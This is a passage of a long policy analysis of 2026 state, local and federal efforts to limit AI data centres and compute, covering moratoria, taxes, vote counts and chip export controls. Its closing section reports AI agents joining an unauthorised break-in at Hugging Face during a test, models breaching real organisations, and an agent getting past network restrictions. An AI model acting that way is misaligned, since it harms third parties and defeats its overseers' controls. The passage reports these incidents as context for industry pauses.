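The B-2 bomber was a $70 billion programme with more than 34,000 workers in 1989. Meta's $50 billion site will have 7,500 workers at its peak and 1,000 afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the bomber's total includes subcontractors across the country, Meta's leaves out the people who make the chips and equipment, and a dollar in 1989 bought more than twice as much as it does now. Even so, a data centre employs far fewer permanent workers in its district, and much of the money for its chips goes to a few companies that have no factory there, so AI compute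 should be easier to cut back.

The burdens of a data centre are also easier to notice than a bomber's, because people living nearby can hear it and blame it for higher electricity bills. Poor places such as Richland Parish may still defend their data centres strongly, as Rebecca Thorpe's work on dependence would predict, but they will often have neighbours who pay higher bills and receive no bonuses.

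AI compute is also harder to cut back than a weapons programme. More than a billion people worldwide use AI services, according to estimates cited by Carpinelli and colleagues, and they could object if prices rose, whereas a bomber has no such customers. Cutbacks could do much more damage to share prices and lenders than ending a single weapons programme would.

Electricity customers could go from opposing a data centre to depending on it. Entergy's contract with Meta lasts 20 years, and consumer advocates warned that other customers would have to pay for the new power plants if Meta then left. That risk is a reason for customers to oppose the data centre before regulators approve the plants, but once Entergy has built them, customers need Meta to stay and keep paying. A government that closed the site early would therefore have to decide who should pay for the plants. It could avoid this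 problem at the next site by pausing the project before the utility started building.

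## State and local limits on data centres

If established suppliers protect their industry, states with fewer data centres should find it easier to restrict them. In 2026, five states with data-centre industries of very different sizes considered restrictions.

| State | Industry in place | Main proposal | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Almost none | Moratorium above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Passed, then vetoed |
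| Minnesota | One Meta site under construction, more than a dozen other proposals | Two-year moratorium | No new rules |
| New York | 30 applications pending | One-year moratorium above 20 megawatts | One-year pause on permits above 50 megawatts |
| Texas | 335 data centres operating | Pause on grid connections, then on state permits | Permits resumed, grid pause apparently still on |
| Virginia | Largest market in the country | Early end to a sales-tax exemption | Exemption kept, new charge on electricity |

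Only Virginia clearly fits the prediction. Texas has the second-most data centres, after Virginia, yet its governor held up far more planned capacity than New York's did. Minnesota has few data centres and added no restrictions. The amount of industry predicts which sites escaped a restriction better than it predicts whether a state imposed one.

### Maine and Minnesota

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres. The bill would have blocked those above 20 megawatts for about 18 months and created a council to help towns assess proposals. Developers had shown little interest in Maine, according to WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026), but a couple of projects had provoked strong local opposition. The Data Center Coalition, a national trade group, warned that a ban would drive developers away. Industry supporters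 said local builders and unions would never learn to build such sites. Both arguments concerned data-centre suppliers that Maine did not yet have, and the legislature passed the bill despite them.

Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed the bill on 24 April. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a $550 million development at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research body in New York. The project had local support. Rebecca Thorpe's work on dependence suggests that small towns that have lost a mill would be among those that defend an employer hardest, though in Jay the employer had not yet arrived.

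The clean-energy tax credits were cut deeply even though they had far more announced projects behind them. In Maine, the project's supporters had to persuade only the governor, and she could side with them without defeating her party's whole programme. Legislators could probably have secured a moratorium on every other site in the state if they had exempted this one.

In Minnesota, State Senator Jen McEwen proposed a two-year pause while officials studied the effects of data centres. The legislature ended its session without passing that or any other new restriction, according to KLFD's *Unions, industry halted new regulations on data centers*. Business groups opposed a bill to stop local officials signing secrecy agreements with developers, and it failed despite support in both parties.

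Tom Dicklich, who leads Minnesota's council of building unions, argued that companies would build the sites somewhere and that the state should get the work. His members already had jobs on Meta's site in Rosemount. He also wanted to give a 2025 compromise law time to work. The law extended a sales-tax break for data centres but made large ones pay the full cost of their electricity and contribute to a fund that helps poorer households save energy. Its recent passage gave undecided legislators a respectable reason to wait.

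Construction workers seem to have had influence in Minnesota that they lacked in Maine, but the comparison is weak because most bills fail in any legislature. In South Dakota, a proposed one-year moratorium failed in a Senate committee after power-plant owners, developers and the governor opposed it. By the Rockefeller Institute's count, 14 states had considered a moratorium by June, and only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one.

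### New York's two moratoria

In May 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium", but on 4 June the legislature passed one by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Its sponsors had cut the pause from three years to one. The bill would stop companies from choosing sites for, building or starting to operate data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It also orders an environmental study, due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. The pause was meant to give legislators time to collect this evidence, but it could end at least six months before they see it.

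In July Hochul changed her mind and ordered a pause of her own. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* describes a one-year halt to state environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education. The order did not affect permits the state had already issued. A developer halfway through building a 200-megawatt site with all its permits could continue under the order, but the legislature's bill might stop the developer from finishing or opening the site.

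Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supported Hochul's order over the bill and called her position "pretty moderate", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). In 1989 the milder plan to halt B-2 production similarly drew votes away from cancelling the bomber. Companies may have accepted a pause only because the legislature had already passed a bill they liked less.

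Hochul made the pause central to her re-election campaign. Voters supported it by two to one in an August poll, although only 2% of likely voters in another poll called data centres their most important issue. She told ABC News that the scale of the 30 pending applications had helped convince her.

As of 23 November, more than five months after the legislature passed its bill, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it. She had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). On 25 November, a reporter interviewed in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) also said the decision was still to come.

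Hochul has also said that after the pause she might want to repeal the sales-tax exemption for very large data centres, and WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports her suggestion that developers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt site would owe $1 billion, or about 2% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI expects such a site to cost. In June the town of East Fishkill, which has about 30,000 residents, passed a three-year moratorium that blocked a proposed one-gigawatt site. If the town received the whole payment for a site of that size, it would get more than $30,000 per resident. Such payments could give data centres local defenders, which they don't have now.

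### Virginia's electricity charge

A Virginia bill for a moratorium had not advanced beyond introduction by June. The main dispute was over the sales-tax exemption for data centres, which the Senate wanted to end in 2027. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger resisted, and the deadlock held up the state budget until 22 June. The final budget passed the Senate 23 to 16 and the House 71 to 22, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). It kept the exemption and added a charge of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use.

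Virginia's exemption spares data centres a 5.3% tax on servers, software and supporting equipment. Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) puts exempt purchases at $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, which implies the state gave up almost $1.8 billion. Louise Lucas, the Senate leader who campaigned to end the exemption, put the current cost at $1.9 billion a year. The legislature's auditors estimated in 2024 that each dollar of tax given up brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue.

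A 100-megawatt site that runs at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour the charge comes to about $9.6 million. At Epoch AI's prices, the site would hold about $3 billion of computing hardware, and the exemption would save the owner $159 million each time the owner fills the building with new hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, that is about $32 million a year, more than three times the charge. The charge adds about 1% to the site's total annual cost, and the owner would have lost far more under the Senate's plan.

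Virginia refunds any data centre electricity tax it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to the electricity each operator uses. The state reaches that limit when the taxed data centres draw an average of about 6.2 gigawatts. If their use then doubled, the total tax after refunds would stay the same and each operator's effective rate would halve. The tax expires in July 2028. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) concludes from the cap and the expiry date that legislators wanted to balance the budget, not discourage construction.

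The charge applies to data centres that already operate, regardless of age. Companies can't avoid it by building their own power plants, because it also covers electricity they generate themselves. It is the mildest of the year's state restrictions for each site but covers the most operating capacity.

Virginia is using revenue from a charge on data centres' electricity to help lower health-insurance rates for 200,000 people. In the opinion article *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) warns that this could give the state a stake in more data centres being built. A cap on the revenue weakens that argument. The state expects to collect the most it can keep, $1.2 billion over two years, so it would gain nothing more from the charge if further sites opened. But it would have good reason to keep the existing sites running and to renew the charge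 in 2028.

### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to stop approving new data centres until they had audited those waiting to connect. He had spent years welcoming data centres to the state. More than 1,800 projects were in the queue, about 90% of them data centres, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Their requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand.

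The audit was narrower than those figures suggest, covering 250 to 300 projects in the first group that ERCOT planned to study, according to HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). ERCOT had intended to check these projects anyway and mainly moved the checks to an earlier date. In August it still hoped to finish studying the group by the original deadline of April 2027.

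Abbott's order did not apply to data centres already in operation, according to Linklaters, a law firm. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order also might not cover projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power without connecting to ERCOT. A developer that could afford gas turbines might therefore avoid the pause.

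Abbott closed some of those gaps on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the halt had no fixed end date. The law firm Bracewell understood it to cover projects whether or not they were in ERCOT's queue.

On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. She had promised a stricter moratorium, so his defeat does not show that pausing data centres lost him votes. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that it could resume work, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. One went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

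The pause on grid connections apparently remains in place. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. The state's environmental agency described the audit as complete, but ERCOT had only finished collecting information about effects on local communities. It must file its findings by 10 December, and the utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

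Hinojosa takes office in January and wants to hold back data centre approvals until the legislature passes new protections, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026). Developers have about two months to obtain state permits before January. Those who start building quickly may be able to claim vested rights against a new moratorium.

When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the first study and provisionally kept 362, totalling 194 gigawatts. The exclusions prevented little construction because many projects in the queue had no financing and no customer. The pause affects sites that are nearly ready to open more.

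ERCOT said it would not let data centres of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power until it had verified them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The pause could therefore delay even a finished building. At Epoch AI's prices, a fully equipped 100-megawatt site costs its owner about $66 million a month even if it uses no electricity. A four-month delay would cost about $260 million, as much as 27 years of Virginia's charge. Owners can reduce the loss by waiting to install the chips or by using them elsewhere, but a pause at this stage is still much harsher than one on new applications.

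The Texas case suggests that even a large, established industry may be unable to prevent restrictions. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*, a Reuters report, describes anger among rural voters and a governor who had supported the industry only months before. Already being in operation may have helped protect the industry's 335 existing sites, but their presence did not protect the next 300.

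### Counting local bans and pauses

Local governments have acted far more often than states. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* gives the best recent count, based on the television station's database of towns, cities and counties that had passed a ban or moratorium by the end of September. These are a little over 1% of the almost 39,000 counties, cities and towns in the United States, though they include places where developers wanted to build.

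Other counts are lower, partly because they are older. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts more than 300 bans between 2023 and June 2026, most of them from 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

Counts depend on the method as well as the date. In September, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, tracked more than 400 local measures, including some that had not yet passed, but listed them in only 17 states. The campaign group Food & Water Watch found at least 26 in California since June, but La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* explains that this figure also includes proposals. If a town passes a pause and then extends it, a count of communities will be lower than a count of measures.

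Denver7's total also includes measures that are no longer in force. The pauses in its database last from 90 days to five years. Some have expired, and two counties in North Dakota lifted theirs early. The number in force on any given day is therefore below 500, perhaps well below.

Totals like these count permanent bans and short pauses equally. Nearly 50 municipalities in New Jersey have banned data centres. In October, Oakland, California, stopped new approvals for only 45 days. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), written for local officials and developers, argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land. That may explain why so many places choose a pause. But the article also notes that few courts have ruled on data-centre moratoria, so New Jersey's bans may survive.

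A lawsuit can be enough to make a small county drop its limits on data centres. Hill County in Texas passed a one-year moratorium in May and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. The county might have won, but a developer can afford to lose such a suit much more easily than a rural county can. Officials in neighbouring counties will have noticed what happened.

### How much construction the local pauses delayed

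SemiAnalysis compared the moratoria with its records of individual projects. It found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in places with a moratorium, but expected delays at only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). New York's pause accounted for 0.8 of the 2.3 gigawatts, and local measures for the rest. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationally in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure, and its forecast had barely changed in a year.

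A moratorium can delay a project only if it covers the site and the type of building, and is still in force when the developer needs an approval. Many moratoria fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they affect almost none of the capacity planned there, and Google is building one campus on land already zoned for data processing. SpaceX's planned site near Brownsville, Texas, is exempt from the city's moratorium because the city had removed the land from its limits. In Guilford County, North Carolina, officials prepared a moratorium although nobody had applied to build a data centre.

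Some pauses do delay data centre projects. A township in Pennsylvania passed one before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the special approval its project needed, which pushed the decision into 2027. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

SemiAnalysis's result probably understates the longer-term effect. Of the 38 gigawatts it expects in 2027, 22 were already under construction and most of the rest had financing, so a pause passed in 2026 came too late to affect them. Sites due to open in 2029 or 2030 would be a better test. The estimate also leaves out the Texas permit halt and projects that developers never proposed because of local hostility. Archie Hall, a journalist at The Economist whom the firm quoted, guessed that the pauses would change where companies build more than whether they build.

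Moving a data centre project elsewhere may satisfy the people who voted for a pause, but it does little to limit the total amount of AI compute. Construction can therefore boom despite hundreds of local restrictions, just as one district can lose a contract without any cut to the defence budget.

### What happened to existing sites

Most of these measures restrict only new projects. According to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026), Pima County in Arizona voted 3 to 2 in September for a 120-day pause that does not cover Project Blue or Project Gravel, the two developments residents had complained about. Even so, the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group, told the county that the pause was illegal.

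CoreSite kept building a 180,000-square-foot data centre opposite a park in Denver after the city passed a one-year moratorium in May. The zoning had allowed the building without a council vote. The moratorium exempted this first phase of the campus but has held up two more buildings planned for the same site.

Vested rights and the taxes that operating sites already pay both encourage this pattern, and their effects are hard to separate. Residents also organise most readily against a building they might still stop.

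A few proposals would have gone further. New York's bill would stop finished sites from opening, as the pause on connections in Texas can. A Wisconsin bill would have barred data centres of 100 megawatts or more from operating until they met certain conditions, and the Rockefeller Institute understood it to cover existing ones. The bill had not advanced past its introduction by June. Abbott also ordered action to penalise, but not close, data centres that had failed to report their water use.

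Courts can void approvals that politicians would have left in place, even in Virginia, the state with the most data centres. In August 2025 a judge there voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, because the county had not properly advertised its public hearings. The developers appealed. At the time of the ruling, the project was still a long way from having a workforce or paying customers.

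New York found it easier to stop new data centres than an existing one, though the sites involved mined bitcoin and did not run AI systems. In June 2022 the state refused to renew the air permit of Greenidge, a company that powers its computers from its own gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake. Greenidge kept operating while it challenged the refusal, and a judge set the decision aside in 2024. In 2025 the company and the state agreed on a new permit with lower emissions limits. A state law of November 2022 halted new permits for bitcoin mines powered by fossil fuels for two years, but it did not stop the mines already operating.

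## National proposals to limit AI compute

State and local limits may only move data centres elsewhere, but a national limit could reduce the total AI compute that the United States builds. The main proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on 24 June.

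### The moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. This makes it wider than the ban on sites above 20 megawatts that people often describe. Other sites are covered only if they exceed 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool the hardware with liquid. A conventional rack draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one that holds 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100. These criteria would therefore cover most large buildings equipped for AI, whatever their owners claimed to use them for, and exclude many ordinary data centres.

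Unlike most state and local pauses, the bill has no exemption for sites that already hold permits or are half built. Finished sites could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so installing faster chips in an existing building might count as one. Chip makers would care a great deal whether it does, because they could otherwise expect to keep selling replacement chips after a halt to new building.

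The ban would have no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before their release, prevent job losses caused by AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to ensure that later data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and are built only where the community agrees. One of the laws would also have to end the ban expressly. Deadlock in Congress now protects private data centres, but once the ban was in force, deadlock would keep it there.

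Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill. The House version began with nine, all Democrats, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. Together with Ocasio-Cortez, they made up about one in twenty House Democrats. The same day, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, endorsed a national moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, responded that this was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

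### A bill almost everyone could support

In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a much weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would have required utility regulators to consider, but not adopt, a standard under which large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need. On 30 September the bill failed to advance in the Senate, where it received 57 of the 60 votes it needed and 43 senators voted against it, according to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026).

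Only four Senate Democrats voted to advance the House-passed data centre bill. "They want it optional, which means zero. We want it mandatory," said Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate. His party preferred a bill from Martin Heinrich of New Mexico that would have directed the federal energy regulator to make large customers pay. Democrats also had an electoral reason to object, because the weaker bill's sponsor, the Republican Jon Husted, was in a close race in Ohio. His party's Senate campaign committee had called data centres the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

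Neither vote is good evidence about the industry's power. The bill would have cost data-centre companies little or nothing, so the 417 votes don't show how many members would impose a substantial cost on them, and the Democrats who blocked it were asking for a stricter rule.

### The November election

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that they won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. According to American Journal News, they later won the two Senate races still undecided that night, for a total of 56.

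*Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) attributes the Democrats' victory partly to the spread of data centres, along with high prices and corruption. In Ohio, former Senator Sherrod Brown beat Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". Voters also approved 38 local ballot measures restricting data centres, according to a count published the day after the election in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

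The local measures are better evidence than Husted's defeat, because those voters were deciding only about data centres. Husted's party lost eight other Senate seats in the same election, during an unpopular war with Iran that had raised fuel prices, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms. He might well have lost even if Ohio had no data centres, though other politicians will still remember the advertisements.

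The midterm results may matter more in the states than in Washington. Democrats took governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of planned US data-centre capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026).

The incoming congressional majorities' most concrete plans concern federal land. Developers have proposed at least 17 data-centre campuses on federal land in six western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. The Trump administration has promoted such sites partly as a way around state and local opposition. Olalde (2026), in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, counts about a dozen Democrats who want to limit or ban data centres on public land. Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill on 11 November that would require Congress's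 permission for each commercial data centre on land run by the Forest Service or the Interior Department. If a developer built without permission on land it had already bought, that land could return to public ownership.

Dexter's bill would not cover every federal site. TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'* describes other projects on Army land in Texas and Utah and at an Energy Department site in Kentucky. Dexter's bill and the moratorium bill will both lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

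### What Congress passed after the election

The outgoing Congress then passed a law that will probably lead to more data centres. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later. It speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and power plants, restricts lawsuits against them, and makes it harder for a later administration to revoke a permit. A shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening new AI sites (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

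The law also contains a compulsory version of the rule that failed in September. A utility may not charge other customers for the extra cost of serving a data centre. It must obtain a financial guarantee or a contribution before work starts, and its contract must recover the cost even if the data centre leaves early, according to Libnanews' *États-Unis : le Congrès accélère les permis d’infrastructure*. If regulators enforce this, households will have less reason to fear a data centre's closure, since they would not have to pay for its power plants.

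The charge is small compared with the industry's spending. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules, according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). The extra $3.5 billion a year is less than 0.5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest in 2026. The estimate excludes the new power generation that data centres will also have to pay for.

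Fifteen Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats voted for BAAJA. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who voted against it, called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data-centre permits, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). The big AI companies avoided public statements on the bill and didn't need to make them, because unions, clean-energy companies and the oil and gas industry were campaigning for it. Many of these groups would gain from power lines and pipelines even if nobody built another data centre. Such support is easy to overlook in a list of the AI industry's suppliers, and it exists in nearly every district.

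### The votes a moratorium would need

Trump has repeatedly defended AI as essential to growth and would presumably veto a moratorium. Supporters would need 60 senators to end debate and, if every member votes, 67 senators and 290 representatives to override the veto.

The table assumes that Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and 255 House seats. Its last column also assumes that as many Democrats would oppose a moratorium as voted for BAAJA.

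| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed with every Democrat | Republicans needed without 15 Democratic senators and 46 Democratic representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 9 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 19 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 35 | 81 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 26 |

Even the last column may overstate support for a moratorium, since a Democrat who voted against BAAJA to protect wetlands or tribal rights may not want to stop construction. Given these numbers, a federal moratorium before Trump leaves office in January 2029 is very unlikely unless he changes his mind.

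Narrower limits could pass as riders on spending bills. Congress could bar the Interior Department and the Forest Service from spending money to approve data centres on public land. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget, joined McGovern on 17 November in calling for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Similar riders could stop the Army and the Energy Department from leasing land to developers, or the Commerce Department from licensing exports of advanced chips.

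Each of these measures works because an agency has to spend money before the project can go ahead. A data centre on private land seldom depends on such spending, so the usual rider would do little there. Congress could put an outright ban in a spending bill, but Republicans would have much more reason to block the whole bill over a ban than over 17 proposals on public land.

A spending bill with the rider in it would still need the votes of at least four Republican senators. But the president would have to risk a shutdown to veto it. The new majorities will get their first chance to pass a rider in February or March if senators extend the current stopgap until then, as they expect to. BAAJA, however, would make it hard to revoke permits that agencies issue before the rider takes effect or after it lapses.

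### China, jobs and growth

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, responded to the bill: "A moratorium is China First" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth*, 2026). An American ban would not bind Chinese companies, which could keep building while their American competitors paused. If AI brings large military or commercial advantages, China might get them first. People who fear losing control of AI could also accept this argument, because the most capable systems might end up with developers that American law cannot reach.

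Sanders's bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. The ban would slow China to the extent that it depends on American hardware, but Chinese companies also make their own AI chips. The ban would also affect allies, since probably no country has laws that meet all of the bill's conditions.

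The bill also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries took part. Their statements are a better argument for an international agreement than for a ban by one country. Fetterman's objection remains strong unless the United States can persuade China to accept limits too.

Supporters of faster building also point to jobs. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote BAAJA, expected it to produce "over 100,000 really good, mostly union jobs". The figure appears to come from an estimate of up to 105,600 jobs through 2040, many of them on power lines and power plants. A moratorium would put only some of these jobs at risk. Sanders's bill would require union labour once construction resumed, but this would do little for electricians who lost work in the meantime.

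White House economists estimated that BAAJA could raise annual economic growth by up to half a percentage point. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, notes that such estimates for other policies have not come true. A moratorium would affect growth differently because it would stop spending that already supports the economy. Ocasio-Cortez said, "We must choose humanity over profit," and the moratorium's sponsors mostly argue about who receives the gains from AI, not how large they are.

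### Control over AI and household bills

The most serious argument for a national limit is that people could lose control of AI systems before governments know how to prevent it. The bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20%. Ocasio-Cortez wants construction to stop until the country has "a framework to adequately address the existential harm AI poses to our society". Companies need large amounts of compute to train and run the most capable systems, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Stopping construction is therefore a fairly enforceable way to gain time.

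The main objection to a moratorium on building data centres is that construction is the wrong target. Finished data centres could keep running, and their owners could use them to train more dangerous systems than any that exist now. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A law on testing or training would address the danger more directly, without restricting the data centres that run hospital software. This is a good objection to relying on a moratorium alone, but a weaker one to using a moratorium to gain time, because progress would probably slow if companies could not add computing power, though nobody knows by how much.

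If the danger is as serious as Hinton believes, the bill's conditions for lifting the ban are also poorly matched to it. Congress could pass a safety law that satisfied him and still have to keep the ban because new data centres might harm the environment. The extra conditions may attract unions and environmental groups to the bill, but they make the ban harder to defend as a safety measure.

Household costs are easier to explain to voters. Ocasio-Cortez listed higher electricity bills "in communities across the country" among the harms of data-centre construction. BAAJA partly addresses this concern. Whitehouse said it would "end data center free-loading", in a statement quoted in WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape*. If he is right, higher electricity bills become a much weaker reason to stop construction.

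The law may not fully protect households. Regulators appointed by an administration that wants more data centres will write some of the rules. A data centre that pays for its own connection and power supply can still push up the market price of gas and turbines for everyone else. But a stricter rule on costs could address much of this, so electricity bills justify a moratorium only if such rules fail.

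### Chip export controls

Chip exports are a test case for whether an established supplier can undo an existing limit on AI compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the rules, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

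Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly that the controls were helping Chinese competitors, and he met Trump in July. Within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

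Nvidia had got the H20 decision reversed in about three months, without needing suppliers in hundreds of congressional districts. Congress didn't vote on either chip. The limit was an executive decision, so Nvidia mainly had to persuade the president and his advisers. The case is therefore evidence of a large supplier's power, but not of political engineering.

Trump also had other reasons to allow chip sales to China. The United States was negotiating with China over rare-earth minerals, and American officials linked Nvidia's H20 chip to those talks. Some of his advisers already believed that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. When Trump approved sales of the H200, he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so the company did not get everything it wanted.

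Nvidia also succeeded in preventing a new limit in Congress in 2025. The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would have made chip makers offer scarce advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the provision, while Amazon and Microsoft, two of its largest customers, reportedly supported it. Congress left it out of the final law.

After Nvidia got much of the American limit removed, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and held up purchases of the H200. Nvidia has so far gained few sales from the change, and in August 2026 it still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast.

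A moratorium passed by Congress would be harder for a supplier to undo, because repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A president friendly to the supplier could still enforce it weakly. The rules for federal land are easier to undo, because a new Interior Secretary could reverse them unless a statute or rider protected them.

### Incidents, pauses and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests.

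OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and stop letting them use tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping. They are much weaker evidence that the industry would accept a compulsory limit, because OpenAI chose what to pause and can choose when to restart. Data centre construction continued, and the largest spenders barely changed their 2026 investment plans that autumn.

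On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and its reported terms do not limit AI compute.

Congress could later turn the accord's promises into law, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month. But the accord also gives undecided legislators a reason to wait, much as Minnesota's recent compromise on data centres did for legislators there. Whether the accord does more to encourage legislation or to delay it will depend partly on whether the auditors find anything and are free to publish it.

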